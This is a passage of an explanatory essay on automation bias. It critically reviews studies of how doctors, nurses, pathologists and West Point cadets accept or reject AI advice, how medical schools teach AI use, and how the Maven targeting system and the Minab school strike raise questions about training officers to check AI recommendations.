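The third trial tested whether doctors do better with on-screen cues about when to be careful. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 trained doctors six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. This time both groups saw planted errors in three of the cases. One group also saw a *nudge*, which consisted of ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and, for each recommendation, a confidence rating with a coloured light.

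ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* explains how the light works. Three models, made by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, each rate their confidence in the recommendation. The light is red if their average rating is below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it is above that but below 100%, and green only at 100%. Suppose ChatGPT's usual accuracy is 90% and the three ratings are 95%, 90% and 70%. The average is 85%, so the light is red. But if the ratings are well calibrated, the advice has an 85% chance of being right, and a doctor who treats red as "reject" will usually be rejecting correct advice.

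Doctors who saw the nudge scored 7.6 points higher, with an interval from 1.4 to 13.9. The nudge probably helped, but the benefit could be anywhere from slight to large. These doctors saw both parts of the nudge together, so the trial can't show which part mattered.

Unlike the error counts in the Berlin experiments, this score covers cases with good advice as well as bad. But half the advice was wrong, which is presumably far more than a hospital would tolerate, and a nudge that helps under those conditions could do harm under normal ones. Here are three ways in which the same 7.6 points could have arisen:

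| Effect on cases with wrong advice | Effect on cases with right advice | Average if half the advice is wrong | Average if a tenth is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| +10.0 | +5.2 | +7.6 | +5.7 |
| +15.2 | 0 | +7.6 | +1.5 |
| +20.0 | −4.8 | +7.6 | −2.3 |

In the bottom row, the lights make doctors reject some good advice. That loss is acceptable when half the recommendations are wrong, but not when nine in ten are right. Before deciding whether to install the lights, a hospital would need to know separately how they affect doctors' responses to good advice and to bad advice.

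Planted errors may also be unusually easy for the lights to catch, because a researcher wrote them and they may not be mistakes a language model would make. When ChatGPT gets a case wrong, the other models may make the same mistake and rate the wrong answer highly. An orange or green light could then make a doctor more likely to accept the error. Testing the lights on ChatGPT's own mistakes would show how often this happens.

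### What would measure the course

The planted-error trial concluded that even AI-trained doctors are vulnerable to automation bias. With the reservation about missing help, that is a fair description of the participants, but it doesn't show whether the course worked, because the trial had no untrained doctors for comparison. The trained doctors lost 28 points per flawed case. Untrained doctors might have lost 45, which would mean the course worked well, or the same 28, or only 15 because they were warier of a tool they did not know. The access trial also measured a model's value only to doctors who had taken a course, and nobody measured its value to similar doctors who had not. Its result therefore does not support its conclusion about "the critical need for AI education".

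No published trial appears to have randomised clinicians to a course of this kind and then tested them with planted errors months later. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot exercise for second-year medical students, which is closer to classroom teaching. *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* describes a 12-month study of 372 senior medical students, but the study relied on the students' own reports of their AI literacy and critical thinking.

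*Artificial Intelligence Legal Literacy and Procedure-Concordant Use of an AI-Enabled Early-Warning System* examined working practice among Romanian hospital nurses. Nurses who knew more about the law on AI were more likely to use the warning system according to procedure. Those who had received governance training also followed procedure more often, but this link weakened once the analysis accounted for their legal knowledge. Training may work by increasing knowledge, or conscientious nurses may both attend courses and follow procedures. The researchers surveyed the nurses only once, so they could not tell which explanation was right.

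A trial that measured the course itself would need four things:

1. Doctors who have not taken such a course are randomly assigned to take it now or later. Those who wait get an equally long course on ordinary diagnosis, so that any improvement is not just the result of 20 extra hours of study.
2. Every doctor sees some cases with correct advice, some with wrong advice and some with none. The researchers rotate the cases, so that each appears in all three forms.
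3. The results show separately how often doctors accept wrong advice and how often they reject correct advice. The researchers then combine the two using the model's real error rate.
4. The doctors return about six months later for new cases, without a refresher. By then the model will probably have changed, so some of the cases should use the new version.

The Lahore group has already built most of what this requires, including the cases, the scoring grid and the course. The main obstacle is finding enough doctors. Suppose each doctor sees four cases with wrong advice, and untrained doctors accept 64% of it, as students given the usual instructions did in Skitka's experiment. If the course cut this to 43%, as explaining the errors did in that experiment, the trial would need about 56 doctors to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. This assumes a slight correlation (0.1) between each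 doctor's answers, which is within the range Goh and colleagues used in their planning. The trial would need about 245 doctors if the course cut acceptance by only ten points, or if a larger effect had halved to about that size after six months. In the second case, all 245 would have to come back to be tested again.

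## What medical schools and hospitals teach about AI advice

All the doctors in the Lahore trials had taken at least ten hours of training on language models. American medicine has no common minimum for such training. Most medical schools now teach something about AI, but how much a student learns about checking its advice depends on the school. For residents, who are qualified doctors in specialist training, it depends largely on their supervisors.

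### How much is required

The best figures come from *Artificial Intelligence Curricula in U.S. and Canadian Medical Schools* (2025), by the Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC). It reports answers from 182 of 208 schools, all but three of them American, and compares them with the previous year's.

| | 2022–23 | 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|
| Schools that answered | 166 | 182 |
| Taught AI in any course | 88 (53%) | 140 (77%) |
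| Taught AI in required courses | 61 (37%) | 107 (59%) |

In the second year, 33 schools covered AI only in optional courses, so their students could graduate without studying it. The share of schools that require it has probably risen since 2024.

Required teaching may mean a single lecture, since the figures don't include hours. The most common required topics were basic concepts (60 schools) and social, ethical and legal questions (57). Only 41 schools reported required teaching on AI in patient care, where students would be most likely to practise disagreeing with a recommendation. Schools could skip questions, so the true numbers may be higher. 30% of schools gave students secure access to an AI tool, and 52% had no policy on its appropriate use.

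Optional courses vary widely. AAMC's *Medical schools move from worrying about AI to teaching it* mentions a new elective at George Washington University and reports that students at the University of Virginia practice using AI to diagnose and treat fictitious patients. *A Case-Based Framework for Teaching Artificial Intelligence Applications in Medical Education* describes an exercise in which students write teaching cases about real AI tools, such as programs that read retinal images. They study how the tool works, what it is for and who is liable for its errors. This should help them judge whether a hospital should buy the tool, but it gives them little practice in deciding whether to trust its output for a particular patient.

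Teaching is also patchy after medical school. In *US Medical Residencies Are Flying Blind on AI Training, National Survey* (2026), directors of internal medicine residencies describe inconsistent formal teaching, while residents take up generative AI informally. In *Teaching Medicine in the Age of AI*, a set of slides for doctors who teach, Hill warns that if teachers don't openly show how they use AI, residents will use it "badly — and privately".

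### Who sets the standard and who tests it

Several bodies have proposed what doctors should know about AI. *What the AI era doctor should know* (2026), a review of proposals published up to July 2025, found that the recommendations for medical students were fragmented. MedBiquitous, an AAMC programme, organised an international committee whose framework for teachers covers 12 domains. The AMA, the main American doctors' association, has decided to write model learning objectives for medical schools and to give practising doctors more access to AI courses.

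The AAMC has tried to produce one national list of AI competencies for students, residents and practising doctors. According to AAMC's *Artificial Intelligence Competencies Across the Learning Continuum*, a working group reviewed earlier proposals, drafted the competencies and revised them after rounds of outside comment. The aim is for doctors to understand the core concepts and be able to use and evaluate AI tools. The AAMC planned to release the final report in fall 2026, and its *AI Competencies Across the Learning Continuum* now presents the list as a framework for safe, effective and responsible use.

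Schools still have to test whether students have the competencies on a list. A school could assess "evaluates AI output" with an essay on AI's limitations, or it could give students 20 recommendations and count how many wrong ones they accept and how many right ones they reject. Only the second test measures reliance. The AAMC's survey results don't cover examinations, and in practice individual schools and supervisors seem to do the assessing. Practising doctors can take courses such as the AMA's case-based series on ethical AI use, but completing a course is different from the practical checks that airline pilots must repeat throughout their careers.

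*Ambient AI* listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's notes. *From authoring to editing*, one of the more concrete training proposals, treats reviewing these drafts as a clinical skill and pairs each part of that skill with an exercise and a way to score it. In one exercise, students correct the factual errors, omissions and invented details in an AI-written note after a simulated consultation. An instructor who knows what was said can count the errors that a student misses.

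### DEFT-AI, step by step

The best-known method for teaching AI use with real patients is a structured conversation between supervisor and learner, which Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin (2025) proposed in *Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use*, published in the New England Journal of Medicine. They were worried about automation bias, *deskilling* (losing a skill), *never-skilling* (failing to develop one) and *mis-skilling* (learning the AI's mistakes). They cite a study in which more than a third of advanced medical students missed a language model's wrong answers about clinical cases.

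The method's name, DEFT-AI, stands for "diagnosis, evidence, feedback, teaching" and "recommendation for AI engagement", as Medical Brief spells it out. Suppose that a resident has accepted the AI's diagnosis of gastroenteritis in the invented case of the woman with darkened palms, high potassium and months of weight loss. The conversation might go like this:

1. **Diagnosis.** The supervisor asks the resident to reason aloud about the patient. The supervisor then asks which tool the resident used, what they typed, and whether the AI's answer added to their own diagnosis or replaced it.
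2. **Evidence.** The supervisor asks which findings support gastroenteritis and which count against it. A resident who had checked only the vomiting and the low blood pressure now has to explain the potassium. The supervisor also asks how the resident verified the answer, and may ask them to present the case again without AI.
3. **Feedback.** The resident says what they missed and what they need to work on, and the supervisor responds. Hill suggests asking where the resident's reasoning diverged from the AI's, and which of the two was right.
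4. **Teaching.** The supervisor fills the gaps, in this case by explaining adrenal insufficiency and perhaps how to ask an AI for evidence against its own answer.
5. **Recommendation.** The supervisor advises the resident on how to use AI next time. For risky or uncertain decisions, Abdulnour and colleagues prefer a "centaur" style, in which the doctor divides up the work and keeps the critical judgments. For well-defined, low-risk tasks they accept a "cyborg" style, in which the doctor and the AI work through the whole task together.

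The question about opposing evidence is clearly better than telling residents to verify, because it makes them re-examine the findings that the AI left out. Hill's question about divergence also covers under-reliance, since the AI may have been right when the learner disagreed with it. Few other courses for doctors give as much attention to good advice that learners reject as to bad advice that they accept.

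The method depends heavily on the supervisor, who needs time for the conversation and enough knowledge to recognise when a diagnosis is wrong. *From de‐skilling to up‐skilling* points out that teachers may be unfamiliar with the tools their learners use. Supervisors also can't discuss AI use that residents hide from them.

UCSF's *Diagnosis, Evidence, Feedback and Teaching (DEFT) AI* offers the DEFT-AI method to teachers at the University of California, San Francisco, and the American Academy of Allergy, Asthma & Immunology (AAAAI) recommends it for specialists in training. AAAAI's handout, *Teaching Fellows About AI* (2026), lists only the first four steps and gives asking the AI to explain its reasoning as an example of teaching. That could backfire, because people in the experiments on explanations tended to accept more advice whether or not it was right. DEFT-AI draws on a synthesis of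 more than 70 earlier publications, which is a reasonable basis for a proposal but doesn't show that residents supervised this way make fewer errors.

### A lecture, a chatbot and 185 students

In a 2026 exercise described in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, 185 second-year students heard a short lecture on what AI can and cannot do, then immediately worked through a case in a web application. They ranked the possible diagnoses, consulted a built-in chatbot, ranked the diagnoses again and rated how much the AI had influenced them.

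The second ranking was more accurate for 65 students, less accurate for 26 and equally accurate for the other 94. Students who did worst at first gained the most. Both those who improved and those who got worse rated the AI as more influential than the rest did. The researchers concluded that students did not appear to reliably distinguish helpful from harmful influence.

The ratings only weakly support that conclusion, because the question didn't ask whether the chatbot's influence was good. A student who dropped the right diagnosis because of the chatbot was also correct to say that it had influenced them. The 26 students are better evidence, since one student in seven ended up with a worse answer after consulting an AI whose limitations they had just heard about.

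The pilot had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the lecture helped. Without the lecture, 50 students might have got worse, or the same 26. Some students would have changed their rankings on a second look at the case, even with no chatbot. We would expect some of the weakest students' large gains anyway, since they had the most room to improve and some had probably been unlucky the first time.

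The pilot does show that a school can run such an exercise with a large group. The exercise also gives teachers something specific to discuss afterwards, since students can see both rankings and try to work out why the second was worse. The researchers recommend that teachers lead this kind of discussion.

The school could easily test the lecture by randomly choosing half of the next class to hear it before the case and the rest after it. If the lecture halved the share of students who got worse, from 28% to 14%, a test with 185 students would have about a two-in-three chance of showing the difference. Combining two or three classes would give a more reliable result.

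### Expertise without AI training

A doctor who knows the subject well may spot bad advice without any course on AI. The 2023 mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, mentioned earlier, is the best-known test of this. It is now old as a guide to AI, but its results are about the radiologists, because the researchers supplied the suggestions rather than using a working product. The 27 radiologists first saw ten mammograms with correct suggestions, which may have encouraged them to trust the system. They then rated 40 more, 12 of them with wrong suggestions.

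| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience seems to have helped radiologists a lot when the suggestion was wrong, without hurting them when it was right. But the most experienced group had only five radiologists, and even they were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The pattern also doesn't hold everywhere. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) cites a 1998 study in which experienced pilots made more omission errors than inexperienced ones.

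The 2026 pathology study, *Stuck on Suggestions*, suggests a less selective effect. In it, 28 people who worked in pathology, most with more than 15 years' experience, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. Two weeks later they repeated the task with an AI's predictions, which were highly accurate for about half of the images. The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the level needed for a common DNA test.

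In 67 of the 560 assisted estimates, participants crossed that line to agree with the AI. They were right to do so 29 times and wrong 38 times. Yet their average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points when they had no time limit. An estimate can get closer to the truth and still end up on the wrong side of the line. For example, if the true figure is 30%, moving from 50% to 24% reduces the error but makes a correct classification wrong.

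The study's 7% rate of automation bias is those 38 cases divided by all 560 estimates. Unlike relative self-reliance, it doesn't measure how often people gave in to wrong AI advice when their own estimate had been right. Some of the 38 may not be due to the AI, because such estimates vary a lot. Nobody repeated the task without AI to measure how often estimates change from right to wrong by chance.

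Participants with more experience moved less towards the AI's prediction. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the AI and 1 means adopting its number, reliance averaged 0.51. It fell by about 0.06 with each step up through the study's four bands of experience, or about 0.18 between people with under five years and those with over fifteen. Only two participants were in the lowest band, so the estimate for that group is uncertain.

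This can reduce acceptance of both wrong and right AI advice. For example, suppose a junior and a senior pathologist both first estimate 18%, and the AI predicts 36%. The junior gives the two figures equal weight and arrives at 27%, while the senior gives the AI's figure a third of the weight and arrives at 24%.

| | Junior | Senior |
|---|---|---|
| Final estimate | 27% | 24% |
| If the true figure is 18% | Wrong side of 25% | Right side |
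| If the true figure is 36% | Right side | Wrong side |

The senior resists the AI's advice both when it is wrong and when it would correct a mistake. This may still be the best policy. If the person's and the AI's errors are independent and neither tends to estimate too high or too low, the most accurate average weights each estimate by the inverse of its error variance, a measure of how widely its errors spread. A pathologist whose variance is half the AI's should give the AI a weight of one third, while one who is only as accurate as the AI should give it a half. Experts who are more accurate than the aid should therefore give its advice less weight, but those who merely feel surer of themselves should not. The study found that people who were more confident in their unaided estimates also relied slightly less on the AI.

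### Training in the task itself

Subject training also seemed to help in a German study of wound care. In *Automation Bias in AI-Decision Support*, Kücking, Hübner and colleagues asked 133 nurses and 77 physicians whether the skin at the edge of a wound had softened from moisture. Everyone judged six images alone and then six with AI recommendations, half of which were wrong. The researchers didn't tell participants that the AI could make mistakes.

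People with certified training in wound care agreed with 29% of the wrong recommendations, compared with 46% for those without it. After adjustment for profession, diagnostic skill and other factors, the difference was 12.5 percentage points (95% interval 5.5 to 19.6). The training was about wounds and not about AI, so this is some evidence that knowing the job is enough to make people less likely to accept wrong AI advice.

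Profession mattered less than the study's summary makes it seem. Physicians and nurses agreed with wrong recommendations at almost the same rate, 37.5% and 39.4%. A gap of about nine points appears only after adjustment, perhaps because more of the nurses had the wound-care certificate. A hospital that let physicians use the tool without supervision but restricted nurses would be using the wrong criterion.

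Nobody assigned the training at random, so the people who sought a certificate may have been more careful to begin with. The outcome also mixes reliance with ordinary mistakes. On a yes-or-no question, someone who is right 70% of the time and never looks at the AI will still "agree" with 30% of its wrong recommendations. The trained group may simply have known more of the answers. The analysis leaves out correct recommendations, so we don't know whether trained staff rejected more of those.

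The researchers recommend intensive training in diagnosis, including plausibility checks. They also note that the staff with the most to gain from the AI were the most likely to follow it when it was wrong.

### Whether to learn the task first

These results are a reason to master a task before using AI on it, an approach Hawley and colleagues considered for Patriot crews. Rehman (2026), in *Ambient AI in Residency Training*, proposes that residents first show they can write good medical notes themselves, then use AI under supervision, and only later use it routinely. Rehman was responding to a pilot study in which ambient AI saved residents more than two hours a week. The study didn't measure whether they could still write a good note themselves.

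If residents had to wait until they qualified to use AI, they would lose those two hours a week at a stage when they may have the most to gain. Beginners tend to benefit most from AI, as the weakest students did in the chatbot exercise. *From de‐skilling to up‐skilling* argues that AI can teach, because doctors review each suggestion before confirming or overriding it. This works only if they do review the suggestions, since a resident who clicks "accept" on every draft gets no practice.

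A more basic objection is that some skills may stop being worth practicing. If an AI becomes much better than any doctor at a task, even a doctor with years of practice may be unable to catch its errors. AAMC's *As AI takes on a bigger role in medical care* reports that speakers at the AAMC's annual meeting in November 2026 urged schools to change quickly and concentrate on doctors' uniquely human skills. But schools can't easily predict which tasks AI will do much better than doctors, and someone still has to care for patients when the system is down or the case is unlike those it learned from.

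Schools can use different orders for different tasks. Students can diagnose practice cases alone and then compare their answers with the AI's, without putting patients at risk. On the wards, it makes less sense to withhold a useful aid from a beginner who might otherwise miss a serious disease. Rehman's rule seems most useful for skills that residents will need to check the AI's work, and least useful for clerical tasks that they could safely forget how to do.

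### Loss of skill in colonoscopy

Doctors who learn a task before using AI may still lose the skill once AI helps them every day. In 2025, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues reported in The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology on four Polish centres that began using AI in late 2021 to spot growths during colonoscopy. They measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer (the adenoma detection rate). The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

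| | Examinations | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Three months before AI, without AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| Three months after AI arrived, without AI | 648 | 22.4% |
| Three months after AI arrived, with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

Without AI, the adenoma detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

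This observational study compared two periods, so something besides AI may have changed between them. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London pointed out that the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully. Omer Ahmad, a gastroenterologist in London who wrote the journal's accompanying comment, took the result more seriously and thought it should temper enthusiasm for adopting AI quickly.

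The bottom row of the table partly supports the sceptics. Even with AI, doctors found adenomas less often than they had without it a few months earlier, although trials have generally found that such systems raise detection. Either the doctors lost more skill than the AI made up for, which would be surprising after three months and thousands of examinations, or the patients or working conditions had changed. Such a change could also explain much of the fall in the unaided group.

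Even if AI did cause the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Doctors used to seeing a box around each suspicious growth may search less actively when the boxes are off. A reminder or a few sessions without AI might correct that habit of attention, whereas a doctor who could no longer recognise a flat adenoma would need retraining. Researchers could distinguish the two problems by testing doctors before and after a period with AI, both on searching whole videos of examinations and on judging growths already marked on the screen. Doctors who still judged marked growths well but missed them in the videos would have a problem with searching.

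A hospital could protect against both problems by scheduling regular examinations without AI and tracking each doctor's detection rate, much as the FAA encourages pilots to fly by hand. Trainees who use AI from their first day are harder to monitor, because they have no earlier rate for comparison. The hospital would have to test them with the AI switched off and compare them with trainees who had learned without it.

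## US Army officers: the West Point experiment and the Maven targeting system

Researchers have tested AI advice on soldiers far less often than on doctors. Kahn and colleagues studied cadets at West Point, which educates many of the US Army's future leaders, and describe their study as the first direct experiment on automation bias in a military group. The cadets followed wrong AI advice less than half as often as young members of the public, and the researchers suggest that military education may be part of the reason. American officers already use an AI system called Maven to find and rank targets. They relied on it heavily in the 2026 war with Iran, but little is publicly known about how its users learn to question it.

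### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

Participants in the experiment looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each one belonged to their own country or to an enemy. A guide showed them what to look for in the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. The experiment had four steps:

1. Everyone completed five practice rounds with clear pictures, no time limit and immediate feedback.
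2. In each of ten test rounds, they had 7 or 10 seconds to identify a partly hidden aircraft. In the five easier rounds they could still see enough to be sure of the answer, but in the harder ones a whole feature could be missing.
3. They then received a recommendation from what they believed was either a human analyst or an AI algorithm. A label said that this source had been through extensive testing or was still being tested.
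4. They confirmed their first answer or changed it. In one of the nine versions of a round, no advice arrived and they could not change their answer.

The advice was right or wrong at random, so about half of it was wrong, regardless of its label.

In May 2025 the researchers invited 529 cadets from a compulsory international relations course, and 236 took part for a tiny amount of course credit. The comparison group came from Horowitz and Kahn's 2022 survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries, which included the same experiment and was reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023). The new study used the 702 respondents who had attended university and were no older than 25.

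### How often people followed wrong advice

The main analysis covers the easier rounds with AI advice, because people could check that advice against the picture.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Trials analysed | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong AI advice when they received it (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not follow right AI advice, as a share of all trials | 44.4% | 45.1% |

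The 3.9% and 8.3% rates cover much the same errors, but the 3.9% includes trials where the advice was correct. This error was impossible in those trials, which made up about half the total, so including them roughly halves the rate. The adjusted rates also account for age, sex, practice score, trust in AI and background in AI. Their 95% intervals are 4.4% to 12.1% for cadets and 15.0% to 21.3% for the public, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

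The adjusted rates may understate the gap between cadets and the public. People can only abandon a right answer if they gave one first, and the cadets probably did so more often, since they got 77% of the practice rounds right, compared with 52% for the public. If each group's first answers in the test were as accurate as in practice, cadets gave up about 11% of their correct answers and the public about 35%. These are rough estimates, because the practice rounds were easier than the test.

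Kahn and colleagues conclude from the nearly equal figures in the bottom row that whatever protects cadets from wrong advice does not make them readier to accept right advice. This would be an important finding, but the figures don't support it well because they seem to include people who had already given the right answer and so had nothing to reject. According to the paper, the analysis covers only advice that contradicted the person's first answer. Since chance decided whether the advice was right, it should have contradicted people's first answers about half the time, whatever their ability. About 524 of the 1,180 easier rounds the cadets completed should have had AI advice, and the analysis covers 516, which is nearly all of them rather than half.

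If so, two groups can get the same score while treating advice very differently. Here are two imaginary groups that each complete 500 trials, 250 of them with right advice:

| Trials with right advice | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| First answer already right | 200 | 130 |
| First answer wrong, then switched | 25 | 25 |
| First answer wrong, and kept | 25 | 95 |
| Counted as not following right advice | 225 (45% of 500) | 225 (45% of 500) |
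| Relative AI reliance | 50% | 21% |

Group A accepts half of the corrections it needs and Group B only a fifth, but both score 45%. The cadets may therefore have been better than the public at accepting good advice, equally good or worse. The researchers warn that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer. They could settle how the cadets compared with the public just by reporting how often people whose first answer was wrong switched to correct advice.

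The experiment also rewarded people for ignoring advice. When half of the advice is wrong, anyone who does better than a coin toss should keep their own answer every time. Cadets changed their answers a little over half as often as the public did, whether the advice came from a person or an AI. This reluctance would have reduced their commission errors even if they were no better at telling good advice from bad. With an aid that is right 95% of the time, the same reluctance could cause more errors than it prevented, as it did for the sceptical trainee in the worked example.

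There is some evidence that the cadets considered how well tested the source was and were not just stubborn. They changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when the label described the source as well tested, and in 4.6% when it said the source was still being tested. The public barely distinguished between the two (11.7% and 11.4%). Giving more weight to a tested system is sensible in general, although it didn't help here because the labels were uninformative. But an officer also has to recognise when a well-tested system is wrong, which a label about its testing can't show.

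### What cadets learn about AI

West Point says that all its cadets, including those who study English or politics, learn to work with AI and other computing tools. The academy describes a path from basic concepts to applied expertise, and wants cadets to use the tools responsibly, solve problems and think critically. Its theme for the 2024–25 academic year, "The Human and the Machine", covered how officers should lead when autonomous systems and AI are changing warfare. Cadets also take courses such as "Introduction to Warfighting", and some have used experimental AI in simulated large-scale combat.

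Kahn and colleagues connect this teaching to the goal of *justified confidence*, which is close to calibrated reliance and means that a person's expectations of a system match its real accuracy. They describe the teaching's aims and themes, but not how many hours cadets spend on it or whether cadets practise rejecting wrong recommendations and accepting right ones. We therefore can't tell which lesson, if any, would have helped them with the aircraft.

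The cadets' attitudes at least fit the academy's aims. They were more likely than the public to see many beneficial uses for AI, but they also worried more about its dangers. Cadets who disagreed that AI is on balance more accurate than people outnumbered those who agreed by about 7 percentage points, while among the public those who agreed were ahead by about 27 points. The cadets' caution was appropriate for the experiment, because half the advice they received was wrong.

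### Other explanations for the gap

The study can't separate the effect of military training from the kind of person who enters West Point, because all the cadets had received training and it was not randomly assigned. The academy selects its students, and fewer than half of those invited took the survey. The cadets also differed from the public group in other ways. 72% were men, compared with 43% of the public group, and more of them studied science or engineering. The public group came from nine countries.

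Another possible explanation is that the cadets, who received an email from the director of their own course, paid more attention. The public group averaged 52% in the practice rounds, where guessing would score about 50%, even with clear pictures, no time limit and feedback after every round. Many of them may not have understood the task or may not have been trying, and people who are guessing have little reason to stick with their first answer.

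The statistical analysis adjusts for practice scores, which did not predict who followed wrong advice. However, five practice rounds are too few to measure ability well. Someone who is right 77% of the time in the long run has about a one-in-four chance of getting exactly three out of five right, and a similar chance of getting all five. Adjusting for these scores therefore removes only part of the difference in skill or effort.

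Knowledge of AI doesn't explain the gap either, at least as the study measured it. Cadets averaged 0.41 on an index of AI knowledge, experience and familiarity, well above the public's 0.25. But people with higher scores were no less likely to follow wrong advice. If cadets avoided errors because of what they had learned about AI, we would expect people with higher scores to make fewer of them.

The relationship between knowledge of AI and errors may be a curve. In the larger survey, Horowitz and Kahn had found something like the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they understand. If a little knowledge of AI increases errors and a lot reduces them, an analysis that looks for a straight line could miss the relationship. Alternatively, military education in general could have helped by teaching cadets to make decisions under pressure. The study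 can't confirm either explanation.

The groups also took the survey three years apart, and chatbots became common in between. Kahn and colleagues argue that the gap matters little because recognising a tail or a wing tip requires no technical knowledge, and because the average person's understanding of AI has probably not changed much. But they accept that some of the cadets' higher AI scores come from greater exposure to AI since 2022. A public group surveyed in 2025 might also have treated the advice differently.

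The Army could test the training directly by having new cadets identify the aircraft when they arrive and again after their AI instruction, while a randomly chosen group takes the same instruction a term later. This would still provide little evidence about serving officers, who may have used a reliable system for months and have orders to carry out. The researchers suggest repeating the experiment with sergeants, mid-career officers and members of other services.

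### What Maven shows its users

The Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir, combines intelligence from many sources and uses machine learning to identify possible targets. It grew out of Project Maven, the Pentagon's first big AI programme. Kahn and colleagues cite a report that with Maven, a 20-person team in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps performed about as well as a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people in the Iraq war.

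A Maven user sees much more than a single yes-or-no recommendation. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, by the US Air Force officer Patricia Brennan, says that the system combined hundreds of intelligence sources to identify and prioritise targets, and that Anthropic's model Claude added a layer of reasoning. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) says that Claude ranked targets by strategic importance and drafted a legal justification for each strike. The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran* describes a smaller role for Claude, which helps identify points of interest for intelligence officers but does not directly create targets.

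Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of CENTCOM, said that humans would always decide what to shoot and when, and that AI could shorten some processes from hours or days to seconds, DefenseScoop reported. Officers planning a strike on a building can often take the time to check the target, unlike a Patriot crew facing a missile. How much time they get in practice depends on the number of targets and reviewers.

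US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war and more than 13,000 in 38 days. If 20 people had each spent a 12-hour shift reviewing the first day's 1,000 targets, each target would have received about 14 minutes of one person's time. With 2,000 people, it would have received 24 hours. This is only an illustration, because the real number of reviewers is not public and staff may have examined many of the targets before the war began. A small team can match a large one's output, but it then has much less time to check each target.

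Brennan argues that analysts must know when to question the machine's recommendations, but there seems to be no public syllabus for teaching Maven's users this skill. It is also unclear whether they practise on planted errors, have to pass a test, or repeat their training at set intervals, as airline pilots do.

### What the rules say about training

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, dates from 2012, and its last known update was in 2023. It fits Maven poorly because Maven recommends targets rather than attacking them. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the directive does not explain how the military should use or test newer AI, although the ordinary rules of engagement still apply. President Trump ordered the Pentagon to revise the directive by early September 2026. A defence official told NOTUS that the operator and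 the commanders above them, not the software, are responsible for using AI tools lawfully.

This makes the operator responsible for catching errors but doesn't say how the military will prepare them to do it. The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the US State Department published in 2023, is more explicit. It says states should train the people who use or approve the use of military AI so that they "sufficiently understand the capabilities and limitations of those systems". The training is meant to help them make sound judgments in context and to reduce the risk of automation bias.

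Nearly 60 countries had endorsed the declaration by October 2024, but it is a political commitment, not a treaty. The clause, as Kahn and colleagues quote it, does not define sufficient understanding or give a way to test it. An army could claim to comply whether it gave officers one lecture or a month of exercises with faulty recommendations. The clause mentions automation bias but not its opposite, so a course that made officers reject most advice, good or bad, might appear to meet it.

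The US Senate's version of the annual defence bill would forbid the military to use AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment". NOTUS notes that the bill does not describe what this judgment would look like. A more practical measure may be the bill's proposed repository of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, described in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Instructors could use these records to show officers where a system goes wrong, as Hawley and colleagues had wanted for Patriot crews.

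### The school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, while classes were in session. Airwars (2026), which tracks civilian deaths in war, counts at least 157 people killed, most of them children. Iranian state media reported 182 deaths.

American officials have told several news organisations that the United States carried out the strike, but the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*). Most of what follows therefore comes from unnamed officials and leaked accounts, and the final report could change it.

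The best-supported cause is outdated information. The school stood beside a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard and had once been part of it. The US Defense Intelligence Agency still labelled the building as military, although publicly available satellite images showed a school. Just Security reports that CENTCOM officers apparently used the old label to create the strike coordinates without checking it against current images or intelligence.

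Other accounts describe chances to catch the mistake:

- Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's software for developing targets had repeatedly warned users to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials ignored the warnings for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).
- An analyst had written a note saying that the site was a school, but those planning the strike missed it, according to The Decoder's summary of a Los Angeles Times investigation.
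- The Pentagon had fewer people working to prevent civilian deaths. Allam (2026), in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, reports that it had ended a programme in 2025 that called for real-time maps of where civilians were.

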